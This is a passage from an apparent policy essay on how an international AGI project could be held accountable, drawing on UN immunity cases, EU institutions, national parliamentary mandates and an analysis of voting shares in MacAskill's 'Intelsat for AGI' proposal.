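If the news had an 80% chance of getting through each link, it would reach the Dutch voter about 33% of the time. A purely Dutch project would have three links (project to minister, minister to parliament, parliament to voter), and the news would get through 51% of the time. But ten countries would have ten chains, and if the four links after the board worked independently in each country, voters in at least one of them would hear the news about 80% of the time. Nearly all the remaining risk would come from the link between the secretariat and the board, which every chain shares.

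The percentages are invented, and a common secrecy rule could block all ten chains at once. Still, the example suggests that an international body may be worse for voters' control than for their access to information. A Dutch voter who hears about the test can vote out her government, but that government has only one of the ten votes. The example also suggests that a treaty should focus on giving the board its own inspectors inside the project.

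### Can such a body be democratic?

In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He reasoned that citizens find it hard to control their own government's foreign policy even in well-established democracies, so they are unlikely to have more control over a body that many governments share.

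Dahl thought that real popular control of international organisations would need international versions of what makes national democracy work. Parties would have to compete for office across borders, ordinary people would have to follow the debate, and the losers would need enough in common with the winners to accept the result. He also saw no obviously fair way to divide votes between large and small countries. He suggested calling these organisations "bureaucratic bargaining systems" and weighing the loss of democracy against their benefits, which might or might not justify it.

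In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, Moravcsik (2004) replies that critics like Dahl compare international bodies with an ideal that no country meets. He thinks the fair comparison is with real democracies, where voters ignore most issues and parliaments leave many decisions to judges, central bankers and technical agencies. His example is the European Union, which at the time could spend only about 1.3% of its members' combined GDP and had no police or army. Ordinary laws needed at least 70% of the weighted votes of national governments, which could recall or re-instruct their representatives at any time. EU officials had the most freedom in fields such as central banking, where national democracies also limit politicians' control.

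This is a good defence of the EU, but much of it would count against an AGI project. The project would need an enormous budget, and its product might matter more than any member's army. Moravcsik doubts that his optimism extends to other international organisations, because it depends on member states being democratic, influential and technically competent. One of his points is more hopeful for AGI. He thinks Europeans take little interest in EU politics because the EU mostly handles subjects they don't care much about. Many people would care about AGI, so they might take more interest in how the project is run.

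Grant and Keohane (2005) argue in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that people who disagree about whether an international body is accountable often mean different things by the word. A body can answer to those who gave it power, or to those whom its decisions affect. The World Bank answers fairly well to the US Treasury and much less well to a farmer whose land a Bank-funded dam will flood. Grant and Keohane mention Joseph Stiglitz, who had to leave his post as the Bank's chief economist after antagonising the US government. In that case the Bank was answering to its most powerful member, which is what its critics object to.

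They identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. Each would apply to an AGI body, though with different strength.

| Mechanism | Who would use it on an AGI body | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The director, over the staff | Dismiss an engineer who skips a safety test | No help if the director ordered it |
| Supervisory | Member governments, through the board | Restrict the project or dismiss the director | The board depends on the staff for its facts |
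| Fiscal | Governments and legislatures that pay | Refuse money for the next data centre | Does little about data centres that already exist |
| Legal | Courts | Award damages or order a halt | The body is probably immune |
| Market | Investors and customers | Stop lending or buying | Few would boycott the most capable system |
| Peer | Other laboratories and safety institutes | Repeat the tests and refuse to cooperate | They need access to a secret model |
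| Reputational | The press and the public | Shame the body and its members | They need to know what happened |

Grant and Keohane find that supervision and funding strongly constrain existing multilateral organisations. They conclude that these bodies are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or undemocratic states. That would probably be true of an AGI body too, at least while it still needed its members' money. But governments, mostly powerful ones, control both supervision and funding. A citizen of a country outside the project would have to rely on courts and bad publicity.

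All seven mechanisms work after the event, although fear of them can change behaviour beforehand. None gives anyone the right to block a training run before it starts.

### Why the courts are usually closed

A convention adopted by the General Assembly in 1946 gives the United Nations immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it. In return, section 29 of the convention requires the UN to provide another way to settle private disputes, such as injury claims.

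Immunity prevents the country that hosts an international body from using its courts to control the body, and prevents judges in different countries from giving it contradictory orders. Without immunity, members of an AGI project would have good reason to fear that a court in the host country could order the project to hand over the model weights.

The European Court of Human Rights tried to balance immunity against the right to a hearing in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two British programmers had worked for years at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, on contract from outside firms. They claimed to be the agency's employees, and the German courts refused to hear them because the agency was immune. The European court accepted this. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and the court found that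 they did because they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board.

A body can keep its immunity even if it offers no alternative, as the same court decided in 2013 in a case about Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys in the Bosnian town in 1995 after overrunning an area under UN protection. Relatives wanted to sue the UN in the Netherlands, whose soldiers had been the peacekeepers in Srebrenica. They had nowhere else to bring their claim, but the court upheld the UN's immunity, partly because the case concerned a military operation that the Security Council had authorised.

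The relatives had more success suing the Netherlands. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10% of the losses of the families of about 350 men whom the peacekeepers had sent out of their compound. People harmed by an international AGI project might likewise have to sue a member state and show that its own staff made the decision that harmed them.

American law once looked more promising. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 2013 the IFC's own ombudsman found that the IFC had supervised the project badly. Farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington in 2015 over damage to their water, land and catch. According to EarthRights International's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al v. IFC*, an account by their lawyers, the IFC had rejected most of the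 ombudsman's findings.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that such organisations normally have only the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity has an exception for commercial activity in the United States. The villagers still lost, because the lower courts decided that their suit was really based on the building and running of the plant, which the IFC had not done itself. In April 2022, seven years after the case began, the Supreme Court refused to hear it again.

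A later case has lasted even longer. Cuban doctors sued the Pan American Health Organization in 2018, alleging that it had profited from forced labour by passing Brazil's payments for their work to Cuba and keeping 5%. In *Ramona Matos Rodriguez, et al. v. Pan American Health Organization*, Judge Garcia (2026) observed that the two sides were still arguing about immunity nearly eight years later. His court rejected the organisation's attempt to appeal an order to produce evidence, so the doctors may get some documents.

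The *Jam* ruling sets only a default level of immunity. *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a law journal's note on the case, explains that a founding treaty can give a body fuller immunity, as the International Monetary Fund's does. The US government can't easily remove that immunity through the courts. In 2025 the Trump administration argued that UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, was not immune from a suit over the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case* reports that the judge disagreed and dismissed the suit, and the plaintiffs have appealed.

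The governments that write an AGI treaty would largely decide whether anyone could sue the project. If they left the default American immunity rule in place, a project that sold access to its model might face suits over those sales. But if a customer used the model to hurt people, a court following the later *Jam* rulings might decide that the suit was about the customer's conduct rather than the sale.

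### Cholera in Haiti

The UN's conduct in Haiti is the clearest example of immunity leaving people without a remedy. In October 2010 the UN sent peacekeepers there from Nepal, which had just had a surge of cholera. Their base discharged raw sewage into a tributary of the Artibonite, Haiti's longest river, and people downstream drank the water. Haiti had no recorded history of cholera before the epidemic, which made about 800,000 people ill and killed roughly 10,000.

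In November 2011 some 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but the UN had never set one up. In February 2013 it refused the claims in a short letter, saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York.

The plaintiffs argued that the UN could not rely on immunity if it had broken its promise in section 29 to provide another way of settling disputes. An appeals court rejected this argument in August 2016, which left the UN with a legal duty that no court would enforce. According to Justia's summary of *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the court held that the UN's immunity does not depend on keeping the promise.

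Bad publicity achieved more. Philip Alston, an independent expert who reported to the UN on poverty and human rights, wrote a scathing report on the UN's refusal to accept responsibility, and the press obtained a draft in August 2016. The UN then admitted it needed to do much more about its part in the outbreak. On 1 December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people, just over six years after the epidemic began.

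Ban also announced a plan to raise about $400 million in voluntary contributions, partly to fight cholera and partly to help the people it had hurt most. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that the UN's cholera fund had received $21.9 million by the end of 2025, about 5% of the target, and nothing during 2025. Some governments paid for cholera work outside the fund. HaitiLibre, a local news site, put early contributions of this kind from Canada and Japan at $7 million. The UN chose to support community projects instead of paying victims individually.

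Every government on the Security Council could read about the epidemic in the newspapers, but none had much to gain from making the UN pay, because the money would have come from its members. The members of an AGI project would have the same conflict of interest if the project harmed people elsewhere.

### What outsiders have won

People have sometimes created a check on an international body where there was none. In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda, which required every state to freeze his assets. He had no hearing and could not see the evidence, and only governments could ask for him to be taken off the list.

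Kadi couldn't sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that put the sanctions into effect in Europe. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because he had been given no real chance to defend himself. The EU listed him again after sending him a summary of the reasons. He sued again, and in July 2013 the court upheld a second annulment because there wasn't enough evidence for any of the allegations.

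The Security Council had meanwhile created an ombudsperson, in December 2009, to examine requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee vote to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the UN list this way in October 2012, eleven years after he went on it. By the early 2020s the ombudsperson had completed about 90 cases, and roughly seven in ten had ended in removal.

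The Security Council depended on European governments and banks to freeze the money, so a European court could annul the freeze. An AGI body that ran its own data centres would depend much less on outsiders to carry out its decisions. The ombudsperson also covers only one sanctions list and relies on governments to share their intelligence. The post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017.

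The World Bank's board created the Bank's Inspection Panel in September 1993 in response to a threat to its funding. In the early 1990s, an independent review had found that the Bank broke its own rules on resettlement and the environment when it funded the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. Campaigners took the case to the US Congress, where a House subcommittee threatened to withhold American funds.

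The panel's three members each serve a single five-year term and can never work for the Bank afterwards. Two or more people who believe that a Bank project has harmed them can complain. If the board agrees to an investigation, the panel reports on whether the Bank followed its own policies, and the management must respond. In its first three decades the panel received about 170 complaints and fully investigated roughly a quarter of them. Its first case led the Bank to withdraw from the Arun III dam in Nepal in 1995. But the panel cannot order the Bank to stop a project or pay anyone, and a critical report may achieve little when the management disagrees with it, as the Gujarat villagers found.

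Internal auditors have a similar weakness. The UN set up its Office of Internal Oversight Services in 1994, after the US Congress voted to hold back part of the American contribution until the UN created such an office. The office produced 58 audit reports on the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food and medicine. Yet an independent inquiry found in 2005 that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments from companies in the programme. The auditors had concentrated on work in the field and looked little at the main contracts. They also depended on the programme's managers for part of their funding, and member states could not routinely ask for their reports until December 2004.

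Staff can take some disputes to tribunals, as Bustani did after his dismissal, but these don't hear complaints from the public.

### The European Union as an upper limit

The EU has stronger courts and a stronger elected parliament than any other international organisation. Moravcsik treats it as one end of the range of existing bodies, so it is a reasonable guide to the best model available for an AGI treaty to copy.

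The Court of Justice can strike down EU laws, and national courts apply its rulings. In April 2014 it annulled a 2006 law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. An Irish campaign group had challenged the law in an Irish court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. An American court applying *Clapper* would have asked the group to prove that the government was likely to look at the group's own records. Secrecy has limits in the EU too. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the European Commission's refusal to give *The New York Times* text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer, because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it didn't have them.

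Voters elect the European Parliament every five years, and turnout was about 51% in 2024. The Parliament can amend or reject most EU laws and the annual budget. It can also dismiss the whole Commission if two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members support the motion. It has never done so, but in March 1999 the Commission under Jacques Santer resigned when it was clear that it would lose such a vote. A committee of independent experts had just reported on fraud and favouritism in the Commission, two months after Parliament demanded an inquiry. In July 2025 Ursula von der Leyen's Commission survived a motion by 360 votes to 175.

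These powers developed over decades. The court dates from 1952, but voters first elected the parliament in 1979, and it gained most of its power over laws through later treaties. The members accepted the court's authority partly because they wanted a common market with the same rules everywhere. They also had to be democracies to join. A coalition that included China could not assume that each member's courts would apply a ruling against their own government.

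The EU's checks are weakest in defence. The treaties bar the Court of Justice from reviewing most foreign and security policy, though it can review sanctions on individuals. In September 2024 it ruled that EU courts could also hear some human rights claims about an EU mission in Kosovo, but not challenges to the mission's political or strategic choices. A decision to train or use an AGI system for military purposes would probably count as a political or strategic choice.

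### How thin are these checks?

Critics often call the accountability of international bodies "thin". The word fits some of the checks above much better than others.

| Check | Closest domestic equivalent | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | A constitutional court | Power over most foreign and defence policy |
| European Parliament | A legislature | A formal right to propose laws, and control over defence |
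| UN sanctions ombudsperson | An administrative tribunal | The final word, and authority beyond one list |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | A parliamentary ombudsman | Power to order a remedy, and sometimes to open a case |
| UN internal auditors | An inspector general | Power to impose penalties |
| Governing board | A legislative committee with control of the budget | Elected members, and usually public debate |

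The EU's court and parliament are strong checks in their own fields. They can overrule the officials they supervise, and the Commission's president has less power over the court and parliament than an American president now has over a regulatory commission. The board of an AGI body could also be a strong check if each training run needed its approval. The other three can fairly be called thin, though even that overstates the protection for anyone injured by a body with full immunity.

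None of the six has governed a secret programme that could decide a war. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 came closer. In it, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither of their countries would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of American, British and Canadian officials in Washington oversaw their cooperation. At its meeting on 4 July 1945, the British members gave their government's consent to using the bomb against Japan.

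On paper, Britain's veto was a stronger check on the bomb than any that Congress or the courts had. But the British barely considered using it, and the committee answered to the governments' leaders, not to their legislatures. When senior American senators learned of the agreement in 1947, they were appalled that another country had a veto, and Britain gave it up in January 1948. The House of Commons first heard the agreement's text in April 1954, when Churchill read it out.

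## Can national parliaments control how their governments vote in an international body?

The British government consented to the use of the atomic bomb without telling Parliament that Britain had a veto. Some parliaments now have much more control over what their governments do in international bodies. They use five main tools, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What the parliament needs to know | When it needs to know |
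|---|---|---|
| Reports after the vote | How the delegate voted, and why | Soon enough to criticise or dismiss the minister |
| Scrutiny before the vote | The proposal and the government's position on it | Before the government commits itself to other members |
| Binding mandate | The same, plus what other members might accept | Early in the negotiations, and again if the proposal changes |
| Approval by a law or formal vote | The final terms and what they commit the country to | Before the government consents |
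| Control of funds | What the body spends and what it wants next | Before each payment |

### The Danish mandate

Denmark joined the European Economic Community in 1973. A month later, a minister came back from Brussels with a deal on pork prices that most parties in parliament rejected. As Olesen, in *How to make parliamentary scrutiny more effective*, recounts, this persuaded Danish politicians that ministers should get parliament's agreement before they negotiate. Folketinget's *Europaudvalgets konsoliderede beretninger*, the Danish parliament's guide to its own rules, sets out how its European Affairs Committee now does this:

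1. The government decides which proposals are important enough to need a mandate. On lesser matters it only informs the committee.
2. It sends the committee written papers eight days before the meeting. It also tells members which points it expects to give "weight", "great weight" or "decisive weight". If Denmark doesn't get a decisive point, the minister will vote against the proposal.
3. The minister presents the government's position in person and answers questions. The public can watch unless the committee and the government agree to close the meeting.
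4. The chair works out how many seats in the whole parliament the objecting parties hold. The minister can go ahead unless they hold a majority.
5. The minister negotiates, and may have to ask for a new mandate if the proposal changes fundamentally.

The Danish parliament's mandate does not legally bind the government. It works because parliament can remove the government, and Danish governments have usually lacked a majority. Ministers often sound out the other parties before the meeting, so an outright refusal is rare.

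The committee handled 81 mandates in the parliamentary year 2023–24 and 71 in 2024–25. Folketinget's *Opgørelse over tilslutning til forhandlingsoplæg i Europaudvalget i folketingsåret 2024-2025* (2025) reports that only six of the 71 met no opposition from any party. The left-wing Red–Green Alliance opposed 37. But the three governing parties opposed none, and they held about half the seats, so the other parties had little chance of stopping a minister. These figures don't measure whether ministers kept to their mandates in Brussels.

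Mandates seem to matter most when a government depends on other parties. *Parliamentary Scrutiny of EU Law Proposals in Denmark* (Finke and Melzer, 2012) studied decisions from 2006 to 2008 and found that a party supporting a minority government tended to ask for a mandate when it feared that ministers would collude with foreign governments against its interests. Coalition partners used mandates to control each other's ministers. Ministers themselves asked for a mandate when the Danish parties were united but most other governments disagreed, presumably because a mandate helped them resist pressure.

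The system's main weakness is timing. In 2021 the EU Reform Group, a group of experts appointed by the committee, concluded in *The Danish Parliament in Europe* that parliament's involvement was "too weak and comes too late". Diplomats had often settled most of a deal before the minister asked for a mandate. Under the current rules, the government should aim to ask at least eight weeks before EU ministers fix their position. Other parliaments have the same difficulty. Jensen and Martinsen found in *Out of Time* that most of them could not keep pace with the EU's growing use of early, informal agreements.

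On the EU's foreign and security policy, the Danish government only has to inform the committee. Olesen adds that the prime minister never asks for a mandate before a summit of EU leaders. An AGI board made up of heads of government, or one that Denmark treated as a security matter, could easily fall outside the mandate system.

The Danish parliament has nevertheless bound its government on security before. Between 1982 and 1988, a majority opposed the minority government's policy on NATO's nuclear missiles and made ministers record Denmark's objections as footnotes to NATO statements. NATO still began deploying the missiles in other countries in late 1983.

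### Other European parliaments

Austria's mandates are stronger in law, since its constitution lets a minister depart from one only for compelling reasons of foreign or European policy. In practice, the governing parties usually control the committee and rarely bind their own ministers. When Britain was in the EU, its ministers were not supposed to agree to a proposal until Parliament's committees had finished examining it, but they could agree earlier and explain why afterwards. The French parliament can pass resolutions on EU proposals, but the government may ignore them.

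The Dutch lower house can appoint one of its members to follow an EU proposal from the beginning. According to Folketinget's full version of the experts' report, half of the national parliamentary chambers in the EU have a similar arrangement. The arrangement gives one member time to become an expert on the proposal, whereas Olesen says that each Danish party in practice leaves nearly all EU business to one person.

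### How Congress directs American votes

The US Congress writes some of its instructions into law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) distinguishes two kinds. A policy mandate requires the American director at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to argue for a goal, such as better workers' rights. A directed vote requires the director to oppose a loan, for instance to a country that fails to meet American standards on human trafficking.

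Similar laws apply at the World Bank. One U.S. law requires American directors to vote against loans to Burma's military government, with an exception for some humanitarian aid. The Treasury must also send Congress, within 60 days, any written statement the American director makes at certain board meetings. Another law covers IMF loans that are unlikely to be repaid in full. If the IMF's board approves one, Congress must receive a report within 30 days. Congress needs that report because the board can approve a loan over American opposition.

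Presidents have complained that such instructions are unconstitutional, but they have mostly obeyed them. *Congress Underestimated* (Daugirdas, 2013) studied forty years of American participation in the World Bank and found that Congress had often shaped that participation. Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), a discussion of her article, accepts that successive administrations largely followed the instructions but suggests that she may overstate how much Congress achieved. Abebe, a participant in the symposium, summarises her as claiming that presidents had to "embrace, if not implement" what Congress wanted.

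A vote directed by a national legislature rarely defeats a loan by itself. The United States has about a sixth of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank's main lending arm, and most loans need only a majority. The Carter administration opposed more than a hundred development-bank loans on human rights grounds, and the banks' boards approved nearly all of them.

Congress has had more success when it could threaten to withhold funding. In 1979 the House voted to bar American contributions to the World Bank from going to Vietnam, a condition the Bank could not legally accept. To keep the contribution, the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, promised Congress in writing that the Bank would make no new loans to Vietnam the following year.

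An instruction about disclosure also worked well. The Pelosi Amendment, a 1989 law, forbids American directors to vote for a project with major environmental effects unless an assessment of them has been available for at least 120 days. The Bank adjusted its disclosure rules to fit. The law gave the Bank's staff a reason to produce the information early, and Congress could write it without knowing anything about a particular project.

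US law requires Congress to approve some decisions before the United States can consent to them. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double its permanent funds and give more votes to countries such as China. The reform needed 85% of the votes, so it could not pass without the United States. Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the next month. In the same law, Congress pressed for the repeal of a rule that had let the IMF make very large loans to countries whose ability to repay their debts was in doubt, and the IMF repealed the rule in January 2016.

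### The Bundestag and the euro rescues

In September 2011, during the euro crisis, Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, rejected complaints against the rescue of Greece. But it ruled that the constitution required the government to get approval from the budget committee of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, before guaranteeing other countries' debts. Breidthardt (2011), in *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts*, reported that the ruling might make it harder for Europe to respond quickly.

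The Bundestag then tried to let a panel of nine members approve urgent or confidential steps by the rescue fund. In February 2012 the court ruled that this excluded the other members from too many decisions. It allowed the panel to act alone only on the fund's purchases of government bonds on the open market, where advance publicity could defeat the purpose. In the United States, the eight members of Congress who may be told of a covert action cannot approve it on behalf of the others.

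Two more rulings in 2012 concerned what the government must tell parliament. *Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings regarding the “ESM/Euro Plus Pact”* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2012) reports that in June the court found the government had infringed the Bundestag's right to be informed about the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's permanent rescue fund. The constitution required the government to inform members fully and as early as possible. In September the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) refused to block the fund, on condition that the treaty's secrecy rules would not prevent the government from informing parliament. Germany included this condition in a declaration when it ratified the treaty.

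German law now requires the country's representative to vote against the fund's major decisions unless the Bundestag has approved them. Germany has enough votes to block those decisions, so the fund cannot make them without the Bundestag's approval.

Requiring the Bundestag's approval has not slowed decisions as much as critics feared. In July 2015 the Bundestag approved talks on a third Greek rescue four days after European leaders had agreed the outline. In August it approved the rescue itself, five days after finance ministers had. It has never refused a rescue, but ministers knew they would have to defend each one before it voted.

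### Does cooperation strengthen governments against their parliaments?

Before he defended the EU's democratic record, Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, argued that international cooperation usually gives governments more power at home. He identified four ways in which this happens:

- **Initiative:** ministers decide what to negotiate, and parliament gets a finished deal to accept or reject.
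- **Institutions:** foreign policy often follows procedures that give parliament less power than it has over domestic laws.
- **Information:** ministers were in the room and know what other governments would have accepted.
- **Ideas:** ministers can present a policy as a duty to Europe or to allies, which makes opponents look disloyal.

Governments can form "executive cartels", in which each helps the others escape control at home. France's representative in Brussels recalled telling the European Commission in the 1980s that France wanted to dismiss 3,000 steelworkers "and it is up to you to do it". *The democratic deficit of EU foreign and security policy* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2002) extends the debate to foreign and security policy, where parliaments generally have even less control.

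Phelan, in *Does the European Union Strengthen the State*, replies that European governments already dominated their parliaments, so the EU could add little to their power. Moravcsik had noted that the French National Assembly considered only 8% of EU directives, but Phelan points out that the French government could make the same kinds of rules by decree without the EU. He also finds that strong domestic institutions kept their power. For example, Germany's upper house, which represents its states, held up an EU directive on packaging until the federal government made concessions.

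The Danish, American and German cases support Phelan on formal power. Congress used the same power over the World Bank that it has over spending at home, and the Danish committee is strong when the government is weak. Moravcsik is more convincing on information. Danish members often heard about a deal only when it was nearly finished, and German members had to go to court over documents.

Most parliaments have little control over secret programmes at home, so they might not lose much formal power if their government joined an international AGI project. But the gap between what ministers know and what parliaments know would probably be far greater than it was over pork prices or packaging.

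### A vote on Friday

Suppose the staff of an AGI project with ten member countries ask its board on a Monday to approve the deployment of a new model by Friday, because a rival is about to release a similar one. The board has three classified documents: American test results, a British study of possible misuse and French intelligence about the rival.

Under a rule called originator control, the state that supplied a secret decides who else may see it. The Dutch minister on the board can read all three documents but cannot show them to the Dutch parliament unless the United States, Britain and France each agree. Dutch security clearances would not change this, because those three states would still decide who sees the documents.

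The German court has upheld this kind of secrecy against parliament. After Snowden's leaks, a Bundestag inquiry asked for the list of search terms that the US National Security Agency had given German intelligence. The United States had not agreed to release it. In October 2016 the court ruled that the government could withhold the list because disclosure might damage intelligence cooperation. A retired judge chosen by the government read the list and reported to the inquiry instead. The same court had required the government to inform parliament fully about the euro rescues, but those did not depend on an ally's intelligence.

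Ordinary scrutiny would be too slow. If the Dutch parliament used the Danish rules and met on Friday morning, its papers would have been due on the Thursday of the previous week, four days before the staff made their request. An emergency meeting could solve the timing problem, but members would still have only the minister's account of why the model was safe.

A report after the vote would tell members of parliament how the minister voted, unless the treaty kept that secret too, but they still couldn't judge whether the evidence justified the vote. If parliament then refused funding, it would be too late to affect this model, though it might delay the next data centre.

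The Dutch parliament could hold a formal approval vote within the week, as the German parliament did in 2015. Members would vote largely on trust, as American congressional leaders did in 1944. But if the law required the minister to vote no unless they approved, governments that wanted the Netherlands to vote yes would have a reason to release the documents.

A parliament could best keep control of its government's vote by writing a mandate in advance. The Danish committee already uses "standard mandates", which set limits for how the government will vote on a group of related technical decisions. A Dutch law could require the minister to vote against any deployment unless independent evaluators had tested the model and a parliamentary committee with security clearance had had access to the evidence for 72 hours. Parliament could write this law without secret information, as Congress did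 with the Pelosi Amendment. The minister might still claim that the tests were adequate when they weren't, so the committee would need its own technical staff.

The treaty could also change originator control by requiring members to let cleared committees in every member parliament see any document the board used. With nine people on each committee, that would give 90 more people access, not counting staff. Some governments might respond by withholding their best intelligence from the board.

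### Tight mandates and deadlock

A minister with no room to compromise may get a better deal or no deal at all. Suppose the Dutch government would accept any testing period between 4 and 12 weeks, and the American government any between 1 and 8. They could agree on anything from 4 to 8 weeks. If the Dutch parliament insists on at least 7, the only possible deals favour the Dutch. If Congress also sets a maximum of 5, no period satisfies both legislatures, even though both governments wanted an agreement.

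In October 2011, Slovakia's parliament was the last of 17 in the euro area to vote on enlarging the temporary rescue fund. It rejected the plan and brought down the government, then approved it two days later in return for an early election. One small country's parliament had delayed the enlargement for the whole euro area, but it did not change the terms of the rescue.

Under majority voting, a tight Dutch mandate might not block anything. The other nine members could outvote the Dutch minister, who would then have no influence on the conditions they set. Denmark's system of weights is a reasonable compromise, because it lets parliament insist on a few decisive points and leaves the minister free to bargain over the rest. For an AGI board, parliament could sensibly insist on independent testing before deployment and leave the exact number of weeks to the negotiators.

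## Would rival member states check one another better than citizens check a government?

The Dutch parliament might know too little to control its minister's vote on an AGI board, but the other member governments would be watching too. They have intelligence services, technical staff and seats on the board, which ordinary voters lack. They would also lose a great deal if one member took over the project. Supporters of an international project therefore hope that rival members would restrain one another, perhaps better than citizens can restrain a government that builds AGI alone.

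### The argument for a coalition

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. He reasons as follows:

1. Each member fears that another will use AGI to disempower it.
2. Few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats. A leader picked at random might, but the median leader of a group very probably doesn't.
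3. Members will therefore probably demand checks and balances before they join.
4. Those checks make it harder for any one government to turn the project into a dictatorship.

Self-interest is enough to produce the fear in the first step. A prime minister who cares only about her own country still has good reason to object if an American president tries to make the AI loyal to himself.

James Madison argued in *Federalist* 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, that each branch of government should have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. But members of Congress often care more about their party than about Congress, as the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006. A German chancellor has no such party tie to an American president, so ambition may be a better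 check between governments than between Congress and the president.

Madison also thought that a government's dependence on the people was the "primary control" and that rivalry was only secondary. In a coalition, rivalry becomes the primary control, because the other governments are much closer to the project than the voters are.

Suppose one in ten democratic leaders would become an autocrat given the chance, and that each leader's character is independent of the others'. A project run by one leader would then have a 10% chance of being run by a would-be autocrat. If nine leaders had equal votes, the median leader would want autocracy only if at least five of them did, and the chance of that is about 0.09%.

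Authoritarian politics often spreads from one country to another, so the true chance would be higher. Forethought cites a survey in which 31% of people in the countries most likely to join thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. That is well below the 64% across all 24 countries surveyed, but not negligible. The median leader also matters only if member states have roughly equal votes, and in MacAskill's plan they do not.

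### Who would win a vote?

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would get 52% and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

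Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Under the draft treaty, major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting what values or loyalties the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and amending or enforcing the treaty.

The list does not include starting a training run, appointing a director or using a model inside the project. The United States could presumably make these decisions alone, although a safety policy that needs two thirds of the votes would set some conditions on them.

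If every share counts, two thirds is 66.7 points. The United States would need another 14.7 points, and the other eight founders have only 15 between them, but it could also get votes from countries that had bought shares. All the other members together have at most 48 points, which isn't enough to pass even an ordinary decision without the United States.

Any four founders can block a major decision, however few shares they hold, because the remaining five are too few to approve it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do this together, and so could the four chip countries. But enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could veto any enforcement against itself.

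The plan gives companies no votes, but neither its footnotes nor its draft treaty settles whether their shares still count towards the total. It is also unclear whether unsold shares count and whether anyone would vote the 10% reserve. The result depends heavily on these three points.

| Shares left out of the count | Points that remain | American share | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
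|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| The 10% reserve | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| The 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If companies bought all of the 23% and their shares didn't count toward the vote, the United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself. It could also have two thirds on the project's first day, before anyone had bought a share. Only the six-founder rule would then prevent the United States from making major decisions alone.

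That rule appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but is missing from the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore rewrite the treaty without anyone else's consent if the 23% is left out of the count. This looks like an oversight in a rough draft. Two sentences would fix it by restoring the founders' rule and setting the threshold at two thirds of all shares, whoever holds them.

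Small founders might also have no seat on the board, which is open only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%.

In the earlier example, the chance that a would-be autocrat controls ordinary decisions is still 10%, because the American leader makes them. On major decisions, a would-be autocrat in Washington would need the support of at least five other founders. If they would agree only because they also wanted autocracy, the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000. But they might agree for other reasons, such as money, military protection or fear of exclusion.

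MacAskill accepts American dominance because he doubts that the United States would join on other terms. He thinks the other countries could bargain by threatening to withhold chips and chip-making machines, to sell them to China, or to start a rival project. These threats might not need to be very credible, he thinks, because the plan would require so little of the United States. Those small demands make an agreement more likely, but they also limit what the checks can do. He holds the proposal tentatively, and he notes in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote it.

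### What happened at Intelsat

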